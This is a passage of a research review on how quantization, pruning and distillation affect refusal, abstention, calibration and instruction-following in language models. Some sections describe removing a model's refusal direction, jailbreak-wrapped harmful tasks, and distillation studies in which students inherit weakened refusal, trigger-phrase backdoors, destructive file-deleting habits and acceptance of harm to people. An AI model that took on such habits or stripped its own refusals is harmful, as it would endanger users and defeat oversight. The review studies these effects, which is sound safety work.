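Random errors of the same size as the real ones shifted compliance by close to zero on average, and mirrored errors shifted it in the opposite direction. The mirrored shifts were not significant on their own, but each differed clearly from the shift in the real build. Compliance also changed roughly in proportion to the amount of real error added. Together, these results tie each shift to the pattern of rounding errors in one build, not just to the size of the errors.

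Rounding errors may not be uniquely harmful to refusal. Llama's compliance fell by 7.3 points with one shuffled error and rose by 6.5 with one sample of Gaussian noise. Many disturbances of this size may change refusal by several points in either direction, depending on their details. Six random errors are too few to establish how unusual the real rounding error was. In Llama, the three shuffled errors produced nearly half the real shift on average, so the exact placement of the errors may not explain all of it.

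Perplexity did not reliably predict which builds would change. Applying half the real compression error raised Llama's perplexity by only about 0.5% but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. In Qwen2.5-3B, another 4-bit format, MXFP4, raised perplexity by about 30%, twice as much as the default format, but had no detectable effect in the forced-start test.

Kaya tried other quantization methods on the two models that had shifted. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0), while a GPTQ build of Llama complied 5.2 points less often. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, which agrees with Kadadekar. Q4_K_M's slightly larger size doesn't explain this, because a different build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same number of bits per weight did shift.

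The two studies' results differ for Llama 3.2 3B, whose refusal rate was over 20 points lower in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds. The studies used different prompts and made their builds with different software. Two builds of the same model can contain different weights even if both were made with AWQ.

The refusal direction does not reliably predict these changes either. In the forced-start test, activations in the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B pointed less strongly towards refusal, as expected. The same was true of an MXFP4 build and a build with bell-curve noise, but neither complied significantly more often.

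### Other tests of the Qwen3 models

Two further studies tested the same small Qwen3 models in different 4-bit formats and got different results. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) used AWQ and a simpler format it calls INT4. The original Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests, the INT4 build with 19.0% and the AWQ build with 11.0%. The test had 300 requests, so the INT4 increase amounts to 13 replies and could be chance. The INT4 build's compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, a larger and more convincing change.

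Refusal wasn't the first behaviour to degrade in this build, though. The share of everyday requests it handled successfully fell from 66.0% to 57.7%, a larger change in percentage points than the rise in unsafe compliance. It still followed explicit instructions almost as well as before.

In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at INT4, but this may overstate the loss of refusal because the judge may have counted some incoherent replies as compliance. Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of the replies as incoherent because of their repetition, compared with 3% before quantization, and the model's score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. When asked for an insult, the INT4 model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuating", which neither refused the request nor fulfilled it.

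Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, used a different 4-bit format, NF4, and found no such loss. On 313 harmful requests, four ordinary chat models refused slightly more often after quantization:

| Model | Refused, original | Refused, 4-bit | Harmful replies, original | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 96.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 78.9% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
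| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 40.3% | 20.4% | 18.8% |

The increases are small enough to be chance, but they rule out a large general decline in these builds. The researchers also looked inside the models just before they began to reply and counted how many safety-related words each seemed ready to use. They then calculated how often a harmful request produced more of these words than a harmless one with alarming vocabulary. In Qwen3-1.7B, this figure fell from 89.5% to about 85% at 4 bits. In the other three models, it changed by less than one percentage point.

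Quantizing a copy of Qwen3-4B whose refusal direction had been deliberately removed reduced its share of harmful replies from 90.4% to 87.5% and partly restored its internal separation of harmful from harmless requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding made the edit that disabled refusal less precise.

### Pruned chat models

Moderate pruning can make a chat model refuse harmful requests more often. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) wrote 225 harmful tasks and placed each in ten jailbreak prompts. They then used Wanda to prune the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and did not retrain the model.

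LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna refused more requests as sparsity in these layers increased to 20%. LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of task, but fell below its original level at 30% sparsity. Mistral's refusal rate, which was very low to begin with, barely changed.

Ordinary skills declined slowly over the same range. LLaMA-2 Chat's score on the MMLU exam fell from 48.3% to 47.5% at 20% sparsity and 47.0% at 30%. Its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 19.7% to 18.2% and then 15.5%, a relative loss of about a fifth. At 30%, refusal and mathematics had both worsened while general knowledge was nearly intact. This gives the hypothesis some support, although refusal had improved at lower sparsity.

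Hasan and colleagues argue that mild pruning acts as regularization, reducing the model's reliance on incidental details. They found that the pruned models' attention was more sharply focused and less drawn to the jailbreak's pretext. Their explanation is plausible, but none of the standard benchmarks they used checks for unnecessary refusals. As with Kaya's Llama build, the pruned models may simply have become more likely to refuse anything written like a jailbreak.

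### Whether refusal goes first

Compressed chat models do not reliably lose refusal before common skills. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds lost it much as the hypothesis predicts, but many other 4-bit builds refused about as often as they did before compression, and some refused more often. Refusal declines more consistently at 2 or 3 bits, where a model's general ability often declines too.

Gaps in the calibration data don't explain the mixed results. If they did, methods that use a calibration sample should damage refusal more than plain rounding. Kadadekar's figures may fit that pattern, but the shift in Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B build came from plain rounding. In Agnihotri and colleagues' test, the AWQ build complied with fewer unsafe requests than the simpler INT4 build. Wanda, which also uses a calibration sample to choose weights, raised refusal at moderate sparsity.

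A better explanation is that compression flips decisions that were already close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Kaya cites an experiment by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit quantization broke the original model's weakest refusals. Compression can also turn a marginal decision to comply into a refusal, so the overall refusal rate depends on how many replies are close to the boundary on each side and which way the compression errors push them. Kaya also cites Peng and colleagues, who found that random changes to a model's weights left its average safety intact until the changes became fairly large.

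Refusals with wide margins should then survive pruning. Hasan and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2 Chat on 5,720 prompts made from a standard list of harmful requests. The model refused 5,699 of them before pruning, 5,706 at 20% sparsity and 5,695 at 30%.

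## What distilled students fail to inherit

A refusal with a wide margin can survive pruning because the pruned model keeps most of the weights that produce it. A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher, so it must learn a behaviour from the teacher's outputs or already have it. If the student lacks the behaviour after distillation, it may have been too small to learn it (capacity), its training outputs may not have included the behaviour (coverage), or the training may have erased it (overwriting).

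These explanations lead to different predictions. If capacity is the problem, a larger student should learn the behaviour from the same outputs. If coverage is the problem, the same student should learn it from more examples. Overwriting is possible only if the student showed the behaviour before distillation. Rarity matters most for coverage, which depends on how often a behaviour appears in the transfer data (the teacher outputs that the student trains on). Even a teacher trained intensively to refuse will produce few refusals in reply to everyday questions.

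### Learning from text and from probabilities

When a student learns from text the teacher wrote, training minimizes this loss at each position:

text loss = −log *q*(*y*)

where *y* is the teacher's token and *q*(*y*) is the probability the student gave it. With access to the teacher's own probabilities, training can instead minimize the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two models agree exactly:

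probability loss = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

Here *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the teacher begins its reply to a borderline request with "Sure" 98% of the time and "Sorry" 2% of the time. A single sampled reply will probably begin with "Sure", but the teacher's probabilities always include the 2% for "Sorry". If the student gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01%, its probability loss is 0.086. Some developers swap *p* and *q* in the formula, which weights each error by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The loss is then only 0.020, and it barely rises even if the student drops "Sorry" altogether. The choice of formula can therefore affect whether a student keeps its teacher's less likely responses.

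Neither formula makes up for missing prompts. If a teacher declines one everyday prompt in 10,000 and a developer collects 10,000 of its replies, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a refusal. If one is, and a student that never refuses has a loss 20 units higher on that reply, the student's average loss per reply rises by only 0.002. The teacher's probabilities on the other 9,999 prompts reveal little about how it handles harmful ones. Adding 100 harmful prompts that the teacher refuses would raise the share of refusals to 1%.

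### Harmless training that weakens refusal

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Each student's teacher was a larger model from the same family, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Training gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the dataset's answers.

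They trained each student once on plain text and once with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the students on the same answers without a teacher. The table shows how often automated judges found that the models complied with harmful requests, using the chat template:

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
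|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

These students already refused most harmful requests before distillation, which did not make them smaller, so lack of capacity cannot explain why they refused fewer afterwards. The training overwrote some of their refusals, and the harmless data did nothing to maintain them. The last column suggests that the teacher was often not the cause either, because fine-tuning without one did about as much damage to Qwen, and to Gemma on SORRY-Bench.

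Training on plain text looks much safer in this table, but part of the damage appears only when the student is tested in the format used for training. When tested without the chat template, the Gemma student distilled on plain text complied with 34.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 27.6% for the one distilled with the template and 17.8% for the original. The students distilled on plain text also improved much less at following instructions.

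Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's chat template, but from their figures, the cause seems to be the combination of the student's and teacher's templates. Gemma complied with 17–18% of the SORRY-Bench requests when only one of the two models used the chat template, and with 51.4% when both did.

### Students that trained on refusals and refused less

Refusals were plentiful in the transfer data used by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected replies from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, and trained three chat models on the text. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, only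 four of which were in the training set. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these prompts. The students' rates were:

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's increase from 12.5% to 13.9% was not statistically significant, but the other two students got worse consistently across repeated runs. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result (19.8%).

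Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. The best supported is that a third of the teacher's replies were "boundary" cases, which discussed a sensitive subject while avoiding harmful detail. A student might learn to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. Removing these replies made two students safer than they were originally, as the last column shows. But the filtered set was little more than half the size of the full one, so some of the improvement may have come from less training.

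The second proposed cause is that students exaggerate their teacher's lapses. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) also found that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher's errors. But Gemma's rate was seven times its teacher's, so copied errors probably aren't the whole explanation.

The third explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which narrow training erases earlier learning. All three students also got worse at school mathematics, which fits this. Gemma remained less safe than the original even when it trained only on simple refusals.

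Some of the additional unsafe replies may reflect a new ability to give usable replies to Swahili prompts. Before training, Qwen3 8B gave unusable replies to 87% of these prompts. After training, the share of unusable replies fell and the share of unsafe replies rose by a similar amount.

Learning from probabilities may not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous conference submission in which it damaged safety about 50% more than learning from text did. Limiting what the training changes seems more promising. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the student as the teacher and added the refusal direction to the copy's activations. The student wrote its own replies to 100 harmful prompts, and the training loss covered only the 50 tokens most closely associated with refusal. Average compliance over seven safety tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B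 and from 5.3% to 4.1% in Llama 3.2 3B, while average scores on general skills changed by less than a point. But none of the main benchmarks directly counted unnecessary refusals, and the teacher also refused harmless requests.

### Habits that the transfer data never shows

Students sometimes pick up traits that do not appear in the transfer data, so the data's coverage alone cannot explain what they inherit. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In one of their experiments, they told a teacher to love cats and had it write number sequences. A student trained only on the numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

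König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much weakened refusal passes through in this way. They suppressed the refusal direction in two chat models, collected their replies to harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the text. They then calculated

transfer ratio = rise in the student's compliance / rise in the teacher's compliance

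At the strongest setting, the Llama-2 teacher's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 97%. Its student complied with 33%, compared with 2% for a student of the unmodified teacher. The student's increase was therefore 0.32 times the teacher's (31 versus 96 percentage points). For Qwen2.5, this ratio was 0.61. Milder changes to the Llama teacher had less effect on its student. When a Llama teacher complied with 45% of the requests, its student complied with 5%, whereas a Qwen teacher that complied with 59% had a student that complied with 25%.

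The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that students picked up their teacher's preference for a particular animal under some LoRA settings, but not when all the weights were trained. When Qwen's default instructions opened the prompts in both training and testing, a student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned them in up to 50.4% of its answers. When the instructions were used in training but left out of the test, the rate was about 13%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

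Destructive habits can pass to students as well. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for safe tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. When students trained on the remaining plans faced ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, they chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, though this rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. The original model did so 1.2% of the time, and students of a similar teacher trained to take reversible actions did so 6.9% of the time.

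The same researchers also trained a teacher to act destructively only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. The result isn't conclusive because the teacher had learned the habit less firmly, but it may be the closest match to a rare behaviour in practice. The other teachers' habits were strong, general tendencies, even though they were missing from the transfer data. Refusal is more like the triggered habit because it appears only in response to certain requests.

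Subliminal learning usually works best when teacher and student start from the same model, but Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found a similar effect across model families. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it, then trained students on each copy's correct answers to science and other reasoning questions. In a test where a business goal conflicted with human safety, Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one.

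About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of this difference. They were mostly ordinary words at points where the two teachers would have continued differently. When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of the training loss, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not shrink it.

The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests, but the two teachers refused them at nearly the same rate, so there was little difference to pass on.

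### Knowledge the teacher no longer shows

A student seems much less likely to inherit knowledge that its teacher has but does not show in its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with further training. A little fine-tuning on Korean text restored the ability. They then distilled the suppressed model into a network of the same size with random starting weights. This student relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it. The results were broadly similar when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract.

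In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two networks to match the outputs of a model that had never seen Korean. One started with random weights and the other with the weights of a model that knew Korean. Their outputs became almost identical, but the second network relearned Korean far faster. Both networks were the same size, so the difference in speed came from their starting weights rather than their capacity.

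Distillation can lose wanted knowledge in the same way. In a larger test on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers suppressed hazardous knowledge, partly damaged the weights, and repaired them by distillation. The model's MMLU score fell by 4.9 points on average. The researchers suspect they used too little transfer data, about 0.015% of the size of the original pre-training corpus.

These findings are compatible with subliminal learning. König and colleagues' students started from the same weights as their teachers, whereas Lee and colleagues' new students shared no weights with theirs. The amount a student has to learn probably matters too. A model that already knows how to delete files needs only a small change to do it more often, but learning Korean takes far more information than unrelated text is likely to contain.

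### Varying the size of the student

No known experiment gives students of different sizes the same transfer data and then tests which rare behaviours they learn from it. Zhang and colleagues tried their refusal data on larger students. Unsafe replies rose by 0.9 percentage points in Qwen3 14B, compared with 2.6 in the 8B version, but by 6.8 in Gemma 3 12B and 8.4 in Llama 2 13B. All these models could already refuse, so the comparison is about how much training overwrote that behaviour, not how much a student of a given size can learn.

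Other studies measured only overall performance. *Rec-Distill* (2026) tested recommendation models with a fixed teacher and found that the share of the teacher's gain that reached the student fell from 73% to 48% as the student shrank from 1 billion parameters to 184 million. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of both teacher and student, kept the amount of training text fixed, and reported average scores.

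*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) came closer to testing unfamiliar behaviour. For each mathematics question, the researchers trained students on the teacher answer to which the student assigned either the highest or the lowest probability. After long training, the lowest-probability answers gave better results in most tests of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, but worse results for the smaller ones, which tended to repeat themselves. This suggests that small students have difficulty learning unfamiliar material even when the data includes it. However, the researchers chose the answers separately for each student, so students of different sizes also trained on different data.

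The effects of capacity and coverage on rare behaviours have therefore not yet been separated. Huang and colleagues' planted tasks could help separate them. A teacher could perform one planted task in 1 of every 100 replies and another in 1 of every 10,000, and students of several sizes could then train from scratch on the same replies.

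## Confidence and admitting ignorance in compressed models

People tend to confuse three things when they ask whether a model knows what it doesn't know: calibrated confidence, internal uncertainty and abstention. Calibrated confidence matches how often the model is right. Some degree of confidence comes with every answer, so an experimenter can't set how often it appears in the training data, as they can with a planted task. Internal uncertainty is any signal in the model's activations or output probabilities that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Abstention is a response such as "I don't know" or "the passage doesn't say", and it is the only one of the three that is plainly a rare behaviour.

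*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had an internal signal that a problem was unsolvable, but often failed to say so. Compression could therefore stop a model from declining to answer without changing its internal uncertainty.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An experimenter sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

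ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ of the *N* answers fall into bin *k*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 | 5 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 | 4 |

The ECE is 12 points. The model is overconfident in every bin, but its confidence still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC is 71%, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence is useless for telling them apart. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 64% would have a perfect ECE of zero and an AUROC of 50%.

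### Early measurements

Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024), in *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, used GPTQ to round the weights of 13 models to 4 bits. The models came from the BLOOM, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral families and had between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on six benchmarks covering common sense, reading and elementary science, and measured a model's confidence in an answer by the probability it gave that answer.

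Quantization generally raised calibration error. In LLaMA-7B, the error on HellaSwag went from 37.8 to about 41.9 points. But on a set of yes/no questions, it fell by about 3 points in the smallest BLOOM and OPT models. Most of the error existed before quantization. On HellaSwag, the four models with about seven billion parameters had an average confidence of 95–96% in their wrong answers, and quantization hardly changed this. It lowered their confidence in the correct option by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

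Confidence shifted most on answers the original model was least sure of. An equal disturbance to every answer would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that compression disturbs uncertain answers more. With two options, confidence depends on the margin between their scores. Reducing that margin by 0.5 lowers a confidence of 99% to 98.4%, but it lowers 60% to 48%, which also changes the answer.

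### Uncertain answers change most

Hua, Lotfi and Chen tested this link between uncertainty and changed answers on a much larger scale in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026). They made five quantized versions of each of ten chat models, 50 in all, and compared them with the originals on 13 datasets about social bias. They scored uncertainty from 0, when a model puts all its probability on one option, to 1, when it spreads the probability evenly across the options.

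Quantization changed 10–20% of answers with an uncertainty above 0.66 but, on most datasets, less than 2% of those below 0.33, as the margin account predicts. Further training that made models less certain before quantization also increased the share of answers that changed. This suggests that uncertainty causes the fragility, although the training may have altered other things too.

Many of these changes did not show up in average bias scores. On one test of multi-turn conversation, 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the average. That figure may be too high, because the AI model that judged the replies tended to report too many changes on some datasets. On two multiple-choice tests, 13–14% of answers changed, again without a significant change in the average. The overall spread of uncertainty also barely changed, because some answers became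 more certain and others less.

Two of the datasets also provide evidence about abstention. In SocialStigmaQA, the unbiased response is usually "can't tell", and the models chose it with near certainty. Quantization changed fewer than 1% of these responses. In BBQ, the correct response is that the answer can't be determined, but the models gave this option almost no probability and divided the rest between two people. Quantization changed 21% of their most uncertain answers. Quantization therefore preserved abstention where the models strongly favoured it, and it could remove little abstention in BBQ because the original models hardly ever abstained there.

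Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of bias scores that changed significantly after compression did not fall steadily with model size. Proskurina and colleagues had found that compression usually changed the probabilities of larger models less. Both results can be true, because small changes in probability can still flip many close decisions.

### Deciding whether a question has an answer

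Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing abstention directly in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. They quantized eight chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits and tested them on nine benchmarks. In one of these, SQuAD2, the model reads a passage and a question and chooses between "answerable" and "unanswerable".

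Models quantized using GPTQ, with Wikipedia text as the calibration data, made the same choice as the originals on only 74.5% of the questions. Ordinary samples may contain too few close decisions of this kind. If 1% of passages involved one, a random sample of 128 passages would have a 28% chance of containing none.

Yang and colleagues therefore scored candidate questions by doubt, defined as 1 minus the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. They filled part of the sample with the most doubtful questions and the rest with ordinary text and random questions. The table shows how often the quantized models agreed with the originals:

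| Calibration sample | SQuAD2 | Six benchmarks where every question has an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 75% doubtful questions | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| 50% doubtful questions | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Questions chosen by low confidence | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| Random questions from the tasks | 82.4% | 83.6% |

The best sample for SQuAD2 was the worst of these four on the other benchmarks. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single recipe preserves every kind of uncertainty. They argue that the share of doubtful questions in the sample should match their share in the model's eventual work. They base this on an upper limit on the mismatch between the two, so it is a rough guide and doesn't predict the best ratio.

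The advantage of the 75% recipe is less secure than it looks from the average. Agreement on SQuAD2 reached 85.0% with 75% doubtful questions, but stayed between 80.8% and 81.4% with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100%. The average also depends heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without it, agreement under the 75% recipe rises to 93.6%, which implies that Llama-3.2-1B agreed with its original on only about 24% of the questions. The share of questions it called answerable must have moved by more than 70 percentage points.

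Nearly all the changed decisions went in the same direction, whereas independent errors would have pushed some each way. This is probably because every question offered the same two options, so an error that favoured one of them would have affected the whole test. A model could therefore start or stop abstaining on almost every question even if compression had destroyed no knowledge about which questions have answers. In the other seven models, agreement was 91–94% with each of the eight leading recipes.

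Quantization worsened calibration less consistently than accuracy. Under six quantization recipes, accuracy fell in 76–85% of the combinations of model and benchmark, while expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 58–67%. ECE is also easier to repair. Temperature scaling raises or lowers a model's confidence by dividing all its scores by one fitted number. On the six benchmarks where every question has an answer, models quantized with Wikipedia text had an ECE 1.5 points above that of the uncorrected originals before temperature scaling and 4.8 points below it afterwards, though the originals would probably improve with the same correction. Temperature scaling can't restore a changed decision because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

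### Confidence in a lost fact

When a compressed model loses a fact, it might become less confident, or it might give a wrong answer as confidently as it once gave the right one. The margin account predicts that, under mild compression, the model already had low confidence in most of the answers it loses and has low confidence in their replacements too.

Wu and colleagues measured confidence in the answers that their compressed models newly got wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, these were the median values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

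| Compression | Little-known entities | Middle group | Well-known entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 30% of weights removed | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 5% of layers removed | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The researchers conclude that compressed models often remain confident in facts they have lost, but the confidence values in the study are adjusted. For each build, they used a fifth of the questions to convert the model's raw confidence into the accuracy that usually went with it. A value of 0.50 therefore means that about half of the answers with a similar raw score were right, so getting some of those answers wrong is not overconfidence.

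Raw confidence gave little warning of these errors. Llama answered only 26% of the PopQA questions correctly before compression, so a typical answer should have a converted confidence of around a quarter. The lost answers scored about twice that, so discarding the least confident answers would have kept many of the lost ones.

A study could settle the question by comparing a model's confidence in each lost answer before compression with its confidence in the replacement afterwards. Wu and colleagues instead compared lost facts with one another, and other studies offer only indirect evidence. On the six benchmarks where every question has an answer, Yang and colleagues' original models had an average confidence of 84% when right and 71% when wrong. After one form of 4-bit quantization that uses no calibration data, the figures were 83% and 71%. The average for wrong answers stayed the same,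 but most of those answers were probably wrong before compression too.

Rarity had no consistent effect on confidence in lost facts. Median confidence was higher for lost facts about well-known entities than for those about little-known ones in 55 of 105 settings on PopQA and 78 of 105 on Head-to-Tail.

ECE is especially misleading when compression is severe. It fell in 100 of the 105 PopQA settings, partly because a model that is nearly always wrong and has almost no confidence is well calibrated. With 2-bit GPTQ, for example, Llama's accuracy was about 1% and its median confidence in lost facts was about 0.03.

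### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Compression can lower a model's confidence without making it worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantized models gave lower probabilities to sentences and described this as greater uncertainty. If every probability falls by a similar proportion, however, the ranking stays largely the same.

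Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested the ranking directly by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. Across four subject areas, the AUROC was 64–68% at 16 bits and 62–71% at 5 bits, with the subjects in the same order. On another measure, which adjusts for each subject's difficulty, arts and literature fell from first place to last after quantization. Cacioli attributes this to the adjustment, which divides by a quantity that changed between the two versions. The study covers one model and only mild compression.

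*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters at 2 to 8 bits. It measured how well the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On trivia questions, medium-sized models at 4 bits did best. Some 4-bit builds of Llama-3-8B did better than the original when the questions contained typos or slang. Larger models were more accurate, but their uncertainty was a poorer guide to their errors.

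Pruned models did worse. As Ayadi and colleagues removed 10%, 30% and then 50% of the weights, both the models' accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates declined. They found no range of sparsity in which a model stayed accurate while its uncertainty estimates collapsed.

### Saying "I don't know"

Small models can learn to abstain. *HalluLens* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 83% of the questions in one test, while the much more capable GPT-4o declined 4%. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the smaller Gemma models gave wrong answers to 89–97% of the questions beyond their knowledge instead of declining. The rate was only 3–4% for GPT-5 nano and mini, but 98–99% for GPT-4.1, from the same developer's previous generation. These differences follow the model's developer and generation more than its size, which suggests that they come from post-training.

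*AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that abstention did not improve with scale. Size may still affect how easily a user can get a model to abstain, because *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that smaller models improved less when the prompt told them they could.

There is very little evidence on whether compression stops models from abstaining in their own words. The SQuAD2 and SocialStigmaQA tests listed abstention as an option, and a model that can select that option might not abstain when it has to write its own answer. Multiple-choice safety tests can miss a loss of refusal for the same reason.

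*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) counted how often models invented software package names in their written output. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the rate on one set of programming tasks rose from 54% to 99% at 4 bits. On another set, it rose from 41% to 43% at 8 bits. A model that abstained when unsure would invent fewer names, but the test did not measure how often the original model abstained. The 4-bit model may also have reached 99% because it could no longer do the task at all.

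Training may be able to restore abstention. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) tested a model after compressing its stored record of the prompt rather than its weights. This compression sometimes removed the evidence needed to answer a question. In those cases, the model gave 232 confident wrong answers before it was trained to abstain and 7 afterwards. After the training, it still answered at least as many of the answerable questions correctly.

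## Common skills that fail before rare knowledge

Most of the experiments so far looked for damage in rare behaviours, so they could have missed larger damage in common ones. Chat models constantly follow instructions, work through problems in steps and end their replies, and they practise all three a lot in post-training. In several studies from 2026, compression damaged these skills while scores on knowledge tests were still fairly high. None of these studies counted how often anything appeared in the training data, so calling a skill "common" is a judgement about what models practise.

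### Following instructions

In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by removing whole groups of connected weights, at sparsities from 10% to 70%. They measured instruction-following with IFEval, a set of prompts whose requirements a program can check. At 30% sparsity, the IFEval score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and the model had largely lost the ability to write output in a required data format. Knowledge and reasoning scores declined more gradually and were still above half their original level at 50% sparsity.

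Many of the pruned models' failures on other tests were incoherent replies rather than real attempts at an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of highly repetitive or looping replies rose from 0.3% to 27% at 50% sparsity. In one, the model tried to work out someone's age by repeatedly adding 3, then answered 9. Salim and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss of mathematical skill is a failure to respond coherently. But the repetitive or looping replies made up only about 30% of the failures, so most of the wrong answers were coherent.

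Their full results also cast doubt on whether instruction-following reliably goes first. In another set of runs, they varied the calibration data, using either passages from books or mathematics problems:

| Version | GSM8K | Knowledge (MMLU and ARC) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.723 | 0.545 | 0.764 |
| 10% pruned, books | 0.187 | 0.505 | 0.702 |
| 30% pruned, books | 0.042 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
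| 30% pruned, mathematics | 0.506 | 0.399 | 0.546 |

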